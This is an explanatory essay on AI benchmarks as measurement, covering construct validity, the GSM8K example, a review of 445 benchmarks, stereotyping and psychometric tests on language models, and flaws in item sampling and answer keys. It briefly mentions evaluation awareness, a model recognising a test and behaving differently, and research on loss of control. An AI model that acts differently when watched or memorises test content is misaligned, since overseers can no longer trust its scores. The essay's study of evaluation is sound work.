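# AI Evaluation as Measurement: Why Benchmark Scores Mislead and What Evaluation Workshops Have Asked For

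## What an AI evaluation is and what makes it a measurement

An AI evaluation is an organised test of an AI system, run to support a claim about it. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare systems. Each question or task is called an item. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to judge whether a new method works, and buyers and governments read them as evidence of what a system can do.

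An evaluation score is usually the percentage of items that a system got right. People use it to support broader claims, such as that a model reasons well or is safe. They can't count reasoning or safety the way they count right answers, so they have to infer them in several steps, each with its own assumption. Psychologists met this problem when they began to test intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have taken much of their vocabulary for evaluation from psychology.

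### One question, from construct to claim

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, with 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and sixteen people share them equally. The task is to find how many cookies each person eats. Four batches make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

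The chain starts with a construct, the quality that the testers want to measure (some papers call it the phenomenon). *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), gives GSM8K's construct as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Anyone testing for it has to assume that the phrase names a single thing that a system can have more or less of. That assumption is doubtful here, because Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their problems partly to reading the question properly and partly to reasoning through the steps.

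The task is the general kind of problem that stands in for the construct. Here, the task is to read a short story about quantities and reply with a number, and the assumption is that a system can do this well only by reasoning. A system might instead recognise a familiar pattern of words and reuse the procedure that usually goes with it, which is why Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a template.

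The problem about Beth's cookies is one item of this task. Using it assumes that its answer key is right and that the items together fairly represent the task. The answer key is easy enough to check. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem went into the set only if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that breaks them. It is harder to establish that the items represent the task. They take two to eight steps and need nothing beyond early algebra, so they represent school arithmetic better than mathematics as a whole.

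A harness is the software that sends test items to a model, collects the replies and computes the score. Testers assume that the replies show what the model can do, but the results can depend heavily on how the test is set up. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model trained to write out its working solved 20.6% of the problems, while the same model trained to give only the final number solved 5.2%. They also gave their models a calculator, because arithmetic slips were a common source of errors. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings in this way, so that a test shows what a model can do, is called elicitation. The software around a model that lets it use tools and work in several steps is called a scaffold. Testers also assume that the model behaves under test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, puts this in doubt.

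The metric turns answers into numbers. GSM8K uses exact match, so on Beth's problem a final answer of 6 earns the point and anything else earns nothing. This assumes that a right number is a sign of right reasoning, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct answer by a flawed route. A model that ignored the sixteen people and added the 4 to the 2 would get full marks. Where a task has no single right answer, testers need human graders or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers), and they must assume that the judge grades well.

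The score is the average over the items, which assumes that every item deserves equal weight and that another run would give a similar figure. In 2021 OpenAI, where Cobbe and colleagues worked, reported that its system had scored 55% on a set of problems from GSM8K and that a small sample of children aged nine to twelve had scored 60% on the same set. For each problem, the system's model produced 100 candidate solutions, and a verifier, a second model trained to recognise correct ones, picked the best. The children presumably gave one answer to each problem.

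The last step is the claim. OpenAI wrote that its system solved about 90% as many problems as real children, which stays close to the scores. It also wrote that the AI of the day was "still quite weak at commonsense multistep reasoning". This second claim is about the construct, so it depends on every assumption made in the earlier steps.

### Reliability and construct validity

An AI evaluation is a measurement rather than a tally because we use it to infer something we can't observe from something we can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference by comparing height with socioeconomic status. A ruler gives a person's height fairly directly, though someone must still decide whether shoes and hair count. Socioeconomic status has to be inferred from evidence such as income, education and occupation. Social scientists ask two questions about any such inference,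 which Jacobs and Wallach quote in their shortest form as "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?"

Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement, or using a second grader, gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year, so the error was probably in the model.

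Construct validity is the extent to which a score is good evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. A test can be highly reliable and still have low construct validity. Suppose someone tries to measure height with a bathroom scale. The scale gives the same person the same reading every time, and the readings even rise roughly with height, because taller people tend to weigh more. But the scale measures weight, and repeating the weighings would not make it a better measure of height.

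Jacobs and Wallach discuss a real case with the same structure. Health providers in the United States used software to select patients for extra care programmes, and many of the models behind it used the future cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Cost is easy to calculate from records, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. But patients who have trouble getting care have different costs from other patients with the same illness. In one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. An AI benchmark can fail in the same way through contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score high on every run, but its score will reflect memorisation rather than the ability the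 benchmark is meant to measure.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity at opposite ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. Running GSM8K twice on the same model therefore tests almost nothing but reliability.

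### Where the idea came from

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers had often validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, meaning an outcome they cared about. This works for an employer who uses a block-manipulation test only to predict good work, but not for anxiety, where no available criterion is clearly better than the test itself.

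Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation describes how well the test predicts sweating, with no further interpretation needed. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might measure academic ambition instead, and deciding between the two takes more evidence. Ambition becomes a less plausible explanation if the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. No single correlation is conclusive. Cronbach and Meehl compare the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of touch, and later trusted over touch because its readings were more regular and a theory of heat explained them.

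Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, brought the various kinds of validity under this one heading and argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On this view, we can't say whether GSM8K is valid until we specify what its scores are meant to be evidence for. Messick also named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow, as GSM8K would be for a claim about reasoning in general. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a model reasons correctly but makes a multiplication error.

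### Kinds of evidence for validity

Bean and colleagues list the main kinds as they apply to language models. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical example of each for GSM8K.

| Kind of validity | Question | What would count as evidence for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a plausible measure of the construct? | A teacher reads the problems and recognises arithmetic reasoning |
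| Content | Do the items cover all the important parts of the construct? | The authors define a range of topics and operations and sample across it |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast something outside the test? | High scorers later make fewer mistakes in checking invoices |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same construct? | Models rank in a similar order on a separate set of word problems |
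| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other constructs? | The ranking is not simply that of a reading test |
| Ecological | Does the test resemble the setting of real use? | The problems look like those that users bring, with typos and missing facts |

External validity, a broader term, is the extent to which a result found under test conditions holds in real use. Papers classify the kinds of validity differently. For example, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predictive validity as a kind of criterion validity, which is agreement with an outside standard.

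These kinds of validity evidence do not carry equal weight. Jacobs and Wallach call face validity a "sniff test", which a measure should pass but which proves little. Discriminant evidence is easy to forget, yet it can seriously undermine a measure. Campbell and Fiske reexamine a 1930s test of "social intelligence" and find that three of its parts agreed with one another no better than they agreed with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was no sign that it measured anything separate. Convergent evidence can give false confidence, since several indicators may agree because they share a bias, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out.

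Evidence of criterion validity is missing altogether for the most worrying properties of AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of research on whether AI could escape human control, leaves out criterion validity because constructs such as situational awareness have no accepted standard to compare test scores against. Psychologists had much the same problem with anxiety in 1955.

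### Machine learning and the "general" benchmark

Machine learning had benchmarks long before it adopted the vocabulary of measurement. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the 1980s, when researchers on speech recognition and machine translation began to share training data and submit their systems to a common evaluator. The tests closely resembled the practical tasks, so there was little gap between what a score showed and what researchers claimed from it. The gap grew when researchers built benchmarks for abstract abilities such as "language understanding".

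Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe the result on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The best systems had approached or passed human performance on all nine, yet leading systems could fail badly on simple cases of the skills being tested. GLUE was also near saturation, the point at which the best systems score too close together to be told apart. Bowman and Dahl ask that a clearly higher score be strong evidence of greater ability at the task, but they concede that "we know of no simple test" of whether a benchmark meets this demand. By then, Jacobs and Wallach had brought the psychologists' tools into research on fairness. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, later pointed out that researchers tend to go straight from a broad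 idea such as "reasoning" to a set of items, without first writing down what they will count as reasoning. The field's standards did not require this step. According to Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, AI researchers mostly understand rigour as the correct use of mathematical and computational methods, which a study can satisfy without any proof that its benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

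Raji and colleagues go further and argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. He finds rooms for arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and then a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. GLUE and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, seem similarly arbitrary to them. GLUE's makers surveyed colleagues informally, received 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet's makers took their categories from an existing English dictionary database, and 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, against about 1% from China. A system that does well on such a collection has shown that it can do the tasks included. Raji and colleagues say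 that adding more tasks would not turn the collection into a measure of general ability, just as adding rooms would not complete the museum.

This argument is weaker where it relies on every test being finite, since a poll of a thousand voters is finite too, and pollsters draw sound conclusions about millions from it. They can do so because they know which population they sampled. Nobody has defined the population of language-understanding tasks, so nobody can say what GLUE is a sample of, and it doesn't meet Cronbach and Meehl's condition for content validity, which requires defining the universe of items and sampling it systematically. That objection is hard to answer, but it leaves open whether results from many different kinds of test could together support a claim about a broad ability, as they might for anxiety. Raji and colleagues still want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks.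 For broader abilities they recommend other methods, such as systematic test suites, error analysis, and experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers use evaluation scores to choose between methods. They also use them to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer who misreads the scores may spend months improving the wrong thing, or release a model with a danger that the test missed.

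A benchmark average is a poor guide to whether a system can do a particular job in a buyer's own organisation. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, in which 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone sorting mushrooms for dinner needs 99% or more. Marketing makes buyers more likely to misread benchmark scores and pay for a system that may fail at the job. In 2021 Microsoft described its model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI", and the Chinese company Baidu had earlier cheated on ImageNet to inflate claims about its products.

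Regulators need evidence about risk, and Carro and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several of its main provisions. A regulator who trusts a poor test may let a dangerous system through or hold back a harmless one. Much of the evidence comes from first-party evaluation, which is testing by the system's own developer, and Carro and colleagues warn that governments may end up relying on incomplete or selectively reported results. Third-party evaluation, done independently of the developer, removes the developer's conflict of interest, but officials can scrutinise the results only as far as the evaluators have documented their methods.

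## Defining what is measured and choosing tasks for it

Benchmark makers take their most important decisions before they test any model. They pick a construct, define it, and choose a task to stand in for it. Careful scoring can't make up for a loose definition or a task that represents the construct poorly. *Measuring what Matters* is the largest study of how well researchers handle these steps. Bean and colleagues presented it in late 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

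### How researchers define and test their constructs

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out most of those that did not introduce a benchmark of the right kind. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper kept, a reviewer filled in a long questionnaire about the construct, the task, the scoring and the claims.

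Most of the papers, 78.2%, define the construct they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Papers with contested definitions make up about 37% of the total. Another 21.8% offer no definition, so about 59% of the benchmarks rest on a contested definition or none.

Authors can't always avoid measuring a contested construct. Harmlessness, for example, has no definition that everyone accepts, so the best they can do is choose a meaning and state it. The reviewers also found that authors' claims fitted the scope of their chosen definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. But results can still mislead readers who assume a different definition. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of "hallucination", which AI researchers have used for output that is nonsensical, contains factual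 errors, goes beyond the text the model was given, or goes beyond the model's training data. One paper could therefore report a high hallucination rate and another a low rate for the same model, and both could be right.

The tasks often don't closely resemble anything people use AI for. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a request in plain English. Another 32.3% use partly real tasks, such as carrying out real shopping requests on a mock website, and 36.9% use representative ones, such as exam-style science questions. Constructed tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and inferring what each speaker believes, appear in 40.7%, and 28.5% use only constructed tasks. A constructed task can be the better choice when real work would mix the ability being measured with several others, but then someone has to show that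 the ability carries over to real work.

Bean and colleagues report that just over half of the papers they reviewed (53.4%) present any evidence that their benchmark is valid, and they counted an argument that the design captures what users want as evidence. They also report that 31.2% compare their results with a more realistic setting. According to the appendix, however, only 23 papers made an actual comparison, and in 119 cases the reviewer had marked the benchmark itself as realistic.

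In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from datasets that were easy to get, which is known as convenience sampling, and in another 27.0% some of them did. The total is therefore 39.3%, although the paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.

As a check on these percentages, two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2P − 1, where P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed. They agreed on whether a paper defines its construct at all for 53.7% of papers, a score of 0.073, barely better than chance. Agreement was also low on how authors sampled their items (0.122), how close the task was to real use (0.146), whether the authors offered evidence of validity (0.305) and whether the definition was contested (0.317). It was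 high on more clear-cut questions, such as whether scoring needs access to the model's internals (0.902).

So the headline numbers are rough, and their decimal places mean little. This doesn't excuse the benchmarks, because if two experts can't agree on whether a paper defines its construct, the definition is probably unclear.

The review has other limits, most of which Bean and colleagues acknowledge. Most papers had a single reviewer. In a check on 50 papers, the screening model wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged in the review. The search stopped at 2024. It covered only leading conferences, so it missed benchmarks from specialist venues and those that companies release without peer review, as OpenAI did with GSM8K.

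The review by Bean and colleagues mainly recorded what benchmark authors wrote down. A benchmark whose authors never argued for its validity may still be valid, just as an untested thermometer may be accurate, though we have less reason to rely on it. Some conclusions drawn from the review are therefore stronger than its data support. In a web summary, Bean and colleagues themselves write that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters", and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review in arguing that many benchmarks are largely useless.

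### Eight recommendations, tried on GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and apply them to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table summarises the recommendations and their application to GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What authors should do | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | State a precise definition, its scope and its parts | Largely done, but the authors do not separate reading from reasoning |
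| Measure only the construct | Control for other skills, such as following a strict answer format | Partly done: the authors gave their own models a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Use representative items | Sample across the whole task, check quality, include known weak points of models | Largely done, but with no reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name the source, its flaws and any changes | No problem, since the items are new |
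| Prepare for contamination | Test for it and keep some items secret | Not done |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report sample size and uncertainty | Done |
| Analyse the errors | Find out what kinds of mistakes models make and why | Not done by the authors, though later researchers did it |
| Justify validity | Explain why the task and scoring suit the construct, and compare with similar tests | Partly done: the authors compare GSM8K with earlier sets of problems, but do not relate it to reasoning in general |

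The second recommendation addresses what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a particular structure, such as a data format, and a model may fail because it gets the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately or letting the model try again. For GSM8K, they propose that models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring software calculates. On the problem about Beth's cookies, a model that wrote 4 × 24 ÷ 16 would earn the point even if it would have made a multiplication error.

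They warn that problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, aren't representative, because the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers, on which language models have done poorly.

Error analysis bears directly on validity. If a model fails GSM8K problems mostly because it misreads them, its score largely measures reading comprehension. Bean and colleagues would have liked each problem to be labeled with how much reading and how much reasoning it requires.

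Bean and colleagues call GSM8K "generally valid" as a measure of performance on grade school maths questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning.

Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. They ask authors to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain whatever they skipped. That would help readers, but a completed checklist shows only that authors addressed a question, and their answer may still be poor. The GSM8K paper does well on the first recommendation because it describes its problems clearly and says that such problems are useful for probing informal reasoning, but it never defines what would count as reasoning. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and lists GSM8K among several mathematics benchmarks that only partly define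 their construct.

### Separating the idea, the definition, the test and the score

Wallach and colleagues first set out their framework in 2024 and expanded it in the 2025 position paper. They adapted it from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, whose field has long had to measure things like democracy that people define in different ways. The framework has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by a term.
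- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, together with the observable signs that will count as evidence.
- The measurement instruments are the practical means of detecting and counting those signs, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every group and every idea of what is demeaning. A team systematizes it by choosing some groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and settling on a definition. To connect the definition with something observable, the team uses research in linguistics and social psychology to list patterns of wording, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each indicator is the number of times one pattern occurs in a model's output, and the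 sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text.

The team builds an instrument only after this step. It has to decide, for example, who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups may notice patterns others miss, and crowdworkers are cheap to hire but need more training. The team also needs a sample of outputs to count them in, and has to know which larger body of text it represents.

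The last step, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, is to check validity at every level. Keeping the levels separate lets evaluators trace a fault to its source. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition needs work, but if a bug drops one pattern from the total, only the software needs fixing. In Wallach and colleagues' own work in industry, someone pointed out that their list had missed the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". A person with no technical training can make that objection to a written definition, but would have trouble finding the same gap in a classifier.

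They argue that machine learning researchers tend to skip the second level. MATH, a set of competition problems, defines mathematical reasoning in terms of problem-solving, while FrontierMath was designed with AI's potential contributions to mathematical research in mind. Both choices are reasonable, but a model's scores on the two are evidence about different things. Even concepts that sound technical require such choices. A company measuring how often its model repeats its training data must decide whether a match has to be 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long or 50, and whether a translation counts. These decisions can change the answer in a copyright dispute.

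Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the field to adopt the framework would take a lot of work, as they say any serious change would. They support the framework with worked examples, but have not run a trial to see whether teams that use it build better tests. The research on stereotyping comes closest to showing what happens when teams do without the framework.

### Two definitions of stereotyping

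StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both from around 2020, are widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. StereoSet defines a stereotype as "a generalized perception of a specific group of humans", as quoted in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025). *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) defines stereotyping more narrowly, as perpetuating over-general beliefs that reproduce harmful social hierarchies. Applying Wallach and colleagues' levels to each definition gives two different tests.

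| Level | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Systematized concept | Any generalised perception of a group | An over-general belief that helps to keep a group in a lower position |
| Instrument | Sentences about any group, checked for whether the perception is common | Sentences about groups with less power, checked also for whether the belief does harm |
| Measurement | How often the model prefers the common perception | How often the model prefers the harmful belief |

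The StereoSet item "He's a brute, just like a typical male" fits the broad definition. It may not fit the narrow one, because it is hard to argue that the belief keeps men in a lower position. A CrowS-Pairs item about a wife's duty to wash the dishes would fit both definitions.

According to *StereoDetect* (2025), the StereoSet benchmark covers gender, profession, race and religion, while CrowS-Pairs concentrates on historically disadvantaged groups and contrasts them with advantaged ones. Neither team systematized its concept of a stereotype, and Wallach and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. A 2021 audit by Su Lin Blodgett and others found many resulting faults. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) lists some, including true statements presented as stereotypes and items that name the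 wrong group, such as Ethiopia where the stereotype is about Africa.

When the annotators for *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* reviewed StereoSet sentences with these faults in mind, they rated 78 of 134 as not stereotyping and 8 as very stereotyping. They considered StereoSet's definition broadly compatible with their own, so the low ratings arose mostly because the sentences didn't fit that definition. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that new annotators confirmed 80% of its own examples and 62% of StereoSet's. This comparison comes from the makers of a rival dataset, but it also suggests that many of StereoSet's examples are faulty.

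Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether the two benchmarks agree about the same models. They ran the gender items on about twenty versions of BERT and two related early language models, some of which other researchers had modified to reduce bias. Each item is a pair of sentences, one stereotypical and one not. They hid each word in turn, recorded the probability the model gave it, and added up the logarithms for each sentence. A model that gave the stereotypical sentence the higher score in half of the pairs counted as neutral, and a share well above half indicated bias.

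The two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, ranked the models quite differently. Their rank correlation was 0.325, which could easily be chance with so few models. Faulty items were one possible explanation, so Zakizadeh and Pilehvar edited or removed them, reducing the total from 462 to 410. The correlation then rose to 0.447. Even after these changes, the standard version of ALBERT-large scored 50.27 on CrowS-Pairs, almost exactly neutral, and 62.24 on StereoSet. A developer who used only CrowS-Pairs would have concluded that the model had no gender bias to fix.

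Next they sorted the items by aspect of gender stereotyping: personality, attitudes, roles and behaviour, or physical characteristics. Roles and behaviour made up 53.5% of the items in CrowS-Pairs and 22.0% in StereoSet. When they reweighted the scores so that all four aspects counted equally, the correlation rose to 0.667. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the benchmark makers' unstated choice about what gender stereotyping consists of.

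The experiment is limited to gender and to old models, and one expert did all the sorting. On the items about roles and behaviour alone, the two benchmarks still hardly agreed (0.303), so sorting by topic did not capture every difference between them.

Some researchers have since tried to supply the missing definitions. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) breaks stereotyping down into features of wording, such as the label a sentence uses for a group, and rates how far each feature encourages readers to see the group as uniform. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines the harm as the real-world effect of certain kinds of statement. That definition calls for yet another kind of test, because counting sentences can't establish what effect they had on anyone.

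### Constructs borrowed from people

A model's output can at least contain stereotypes. Many evaluations go further and credit models with qualities that psychologists defined for humans, such as intelligence or personality, often using tests made for humans. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

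The argument against applying human psychological tests to language models has two parts. First, psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that does not include language models. Second, the construct being tested may not apply to language models, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives.

The technical requirement they have in mind is measurement invariance. In a simple model of a personality test, the answer to item *i* is

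X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*

where ξ is the person's true level of the trait, α*ᵢ* is the item's baseline, λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the trait moves the answer, and ε*ᵢ* is noise. The test is invariant between two groups if people with the same ξ give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If λ*ᵢ* is large for people and near zero for language models, the same answer is informative about a person and nearly worthless about a model.

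A model and a person can get similar average scores on a personality test without having the same trait. Suppose a test of extraversion includes "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", with answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 on the first and 2 on the second, which is scored in reverse, for an average of 3. Human averages on one standard personality test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that gives the same answer whatever the question can score close to an average person.

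*GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and others that gave 29 psychological tests to 56 models. Some test items are reversed, so that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait being measured. In people, scores on the normal and reversed items have correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, negative as they should be. In the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. The usual check for internal consistency doesn't reliably detect this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models' answers to a personality test looked consistent by that check but did not group into the five traits the test is meant to measure.

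In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' test scores with their behaviour. To test for sexism, they gave the models a standard questionnaire, then asked for reference letters for male and female candidates and counted the gender-stereotyped words. For racism, they used a questionnaire and asked the models to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.47, about the same as in people. But the models that scored as less sexist or less racist tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score and wrote letters praising women for their warmth.

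Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt questionnaire item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one practical task for each construct, and a different task might have given a different result. Still, a company that relied on the questionnaire could have released the worse model.

One reply is that the standard is too strict. *GYROval* notes that measurement invariance often fails between human cultures too. Only one part of an index of emancipative values that social scientists use in international surveys meets the standard across countries, and the index's creator rejects the strict requirement. The reply is fair for small departures from invariance, but it doesn't help much with the results of Meyer and others, where agreeing with a statement went along with agreeing with its opposite.

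*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes starting from the human theory of reasoning and testing how much of it holds for models, because people will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. Following Cronbach and Meehl, Freiesleben would define reasoning by its place in a network of relations. In the leading theory of human abilities, for example, people who reason well tend to have good working memory, while emotional intelligence is expected to be largely independent of reasoning. Researchers would draw up such a network, build tests for the narrow tasks within it, and check whether models' scores show the predicted pattern. If they don't, either the tests or the network must change. This method doesn't require assuming that a thing called reasoning exists inside the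 model.

This makes the question testable, but some of the tests are easy to pass. Sühr and colleagues point out that scores on different benchmarks may rise together simply because some models were trained with more computing power and data. If so, a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory is weak evidence for the human theory. Predictions that two abilities are unrelated are harder to satisfy, because a general advantage of larger models would tend to make the scores correlate. Freiesleben also concedes that when a prediction fails, there is no straightforward way to tell whether the test or the theory is wrong.

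The alternative is to start from the models. Sühr and colleagues want new constructs based on how models differ, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise favours building constructs from benchmark data. But a test has to be calibrated on a population, and nobody has settled what counts as a population of language models. Thousands of models are available, but many are variants of a few originals, and researchers disagree on whether one model is more like a person or a crowd. Some would avoid the question by using benchmarks only to rank models, which requires no claim about human traits.

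The objection is much weaker against a narrow claim. "This model solves school arithmetic problems" describes a task, and a model can do the task whether or not it resembles a child. For broader claims, Jung and colleagues suggest keeping the human theory and replacing the questionnaire. They chose reference letters as their test because research on people had linked sexist attitudes to harsher judgements of female job applicants. They used the theory to choose the test and took their evidence from what the models wrote.

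## Test questions: sampling, wrong answer keys, contamination and saturation

Once the makers of a benchmark have chosen a task, they need questions that represent it fairly, have correct answer keys, and are new to the models being tested.

### Items as a sample

Suppose a model solves 95% of problems with easy numbers, like those in the AIME contest, and 60% of similar problems with large numbers, and users give it both kinds equally often. It will solve about 78% of their problems. But it will score about 95% on a benchmark built from AIME problems, and adding more AIME problems won't lower that score.

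Reusing AIME problems because they are readily available is convenience sampling. In targeted sampling, a benchmark's makers first describe the full range of problems, for instance by topic and by the size of the numbers, and then choose some from each part. In random sampling, they draw from a list of all the problems, which lets them calculate how far the score is likely to be from the score on the whole list, but nobody has such a list for reasoning problems. Bean and colleagues found at least some random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

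A targeted sample can suit its purpose and still mislead a reader who takes it for a random one. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests whether AI can settle conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website lists 652 that are still open, and Bloom chose 68 of them for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other AIs solved none. This result fairly compares the five AIs on hard problems that mathematicians care about, but it doesn't estimate what share of all 652 an AI could solve, which may be higher.

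The mix of questions can also decide which model comes first. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a very hard test, now 2,500 questions long, that covers many academic fields. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reports 68% on HLE-Diamond for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. The models tied at 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole gap comes from the knowledge half, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

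### Wrong answer keys

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. A model's score is then

S = (1 − e)a + em

where e is the share of wrong keys (0.05), a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is how often its answer matches a wrong key. For a model that always gives the right answer, a is 1 and m is 0, so it scores 95%. Two models with true accuracies of 99% and 97% score about 94% and 92%. The first makes a third as many mistakes as the second, but the recorded error rates are 6% and 8%, and most of those errors are in the key.

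Memorising wrong answer keys can even reverse the ranking. A model that gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and has memorised all the wrong keys scores 95.3%, ahead of both.

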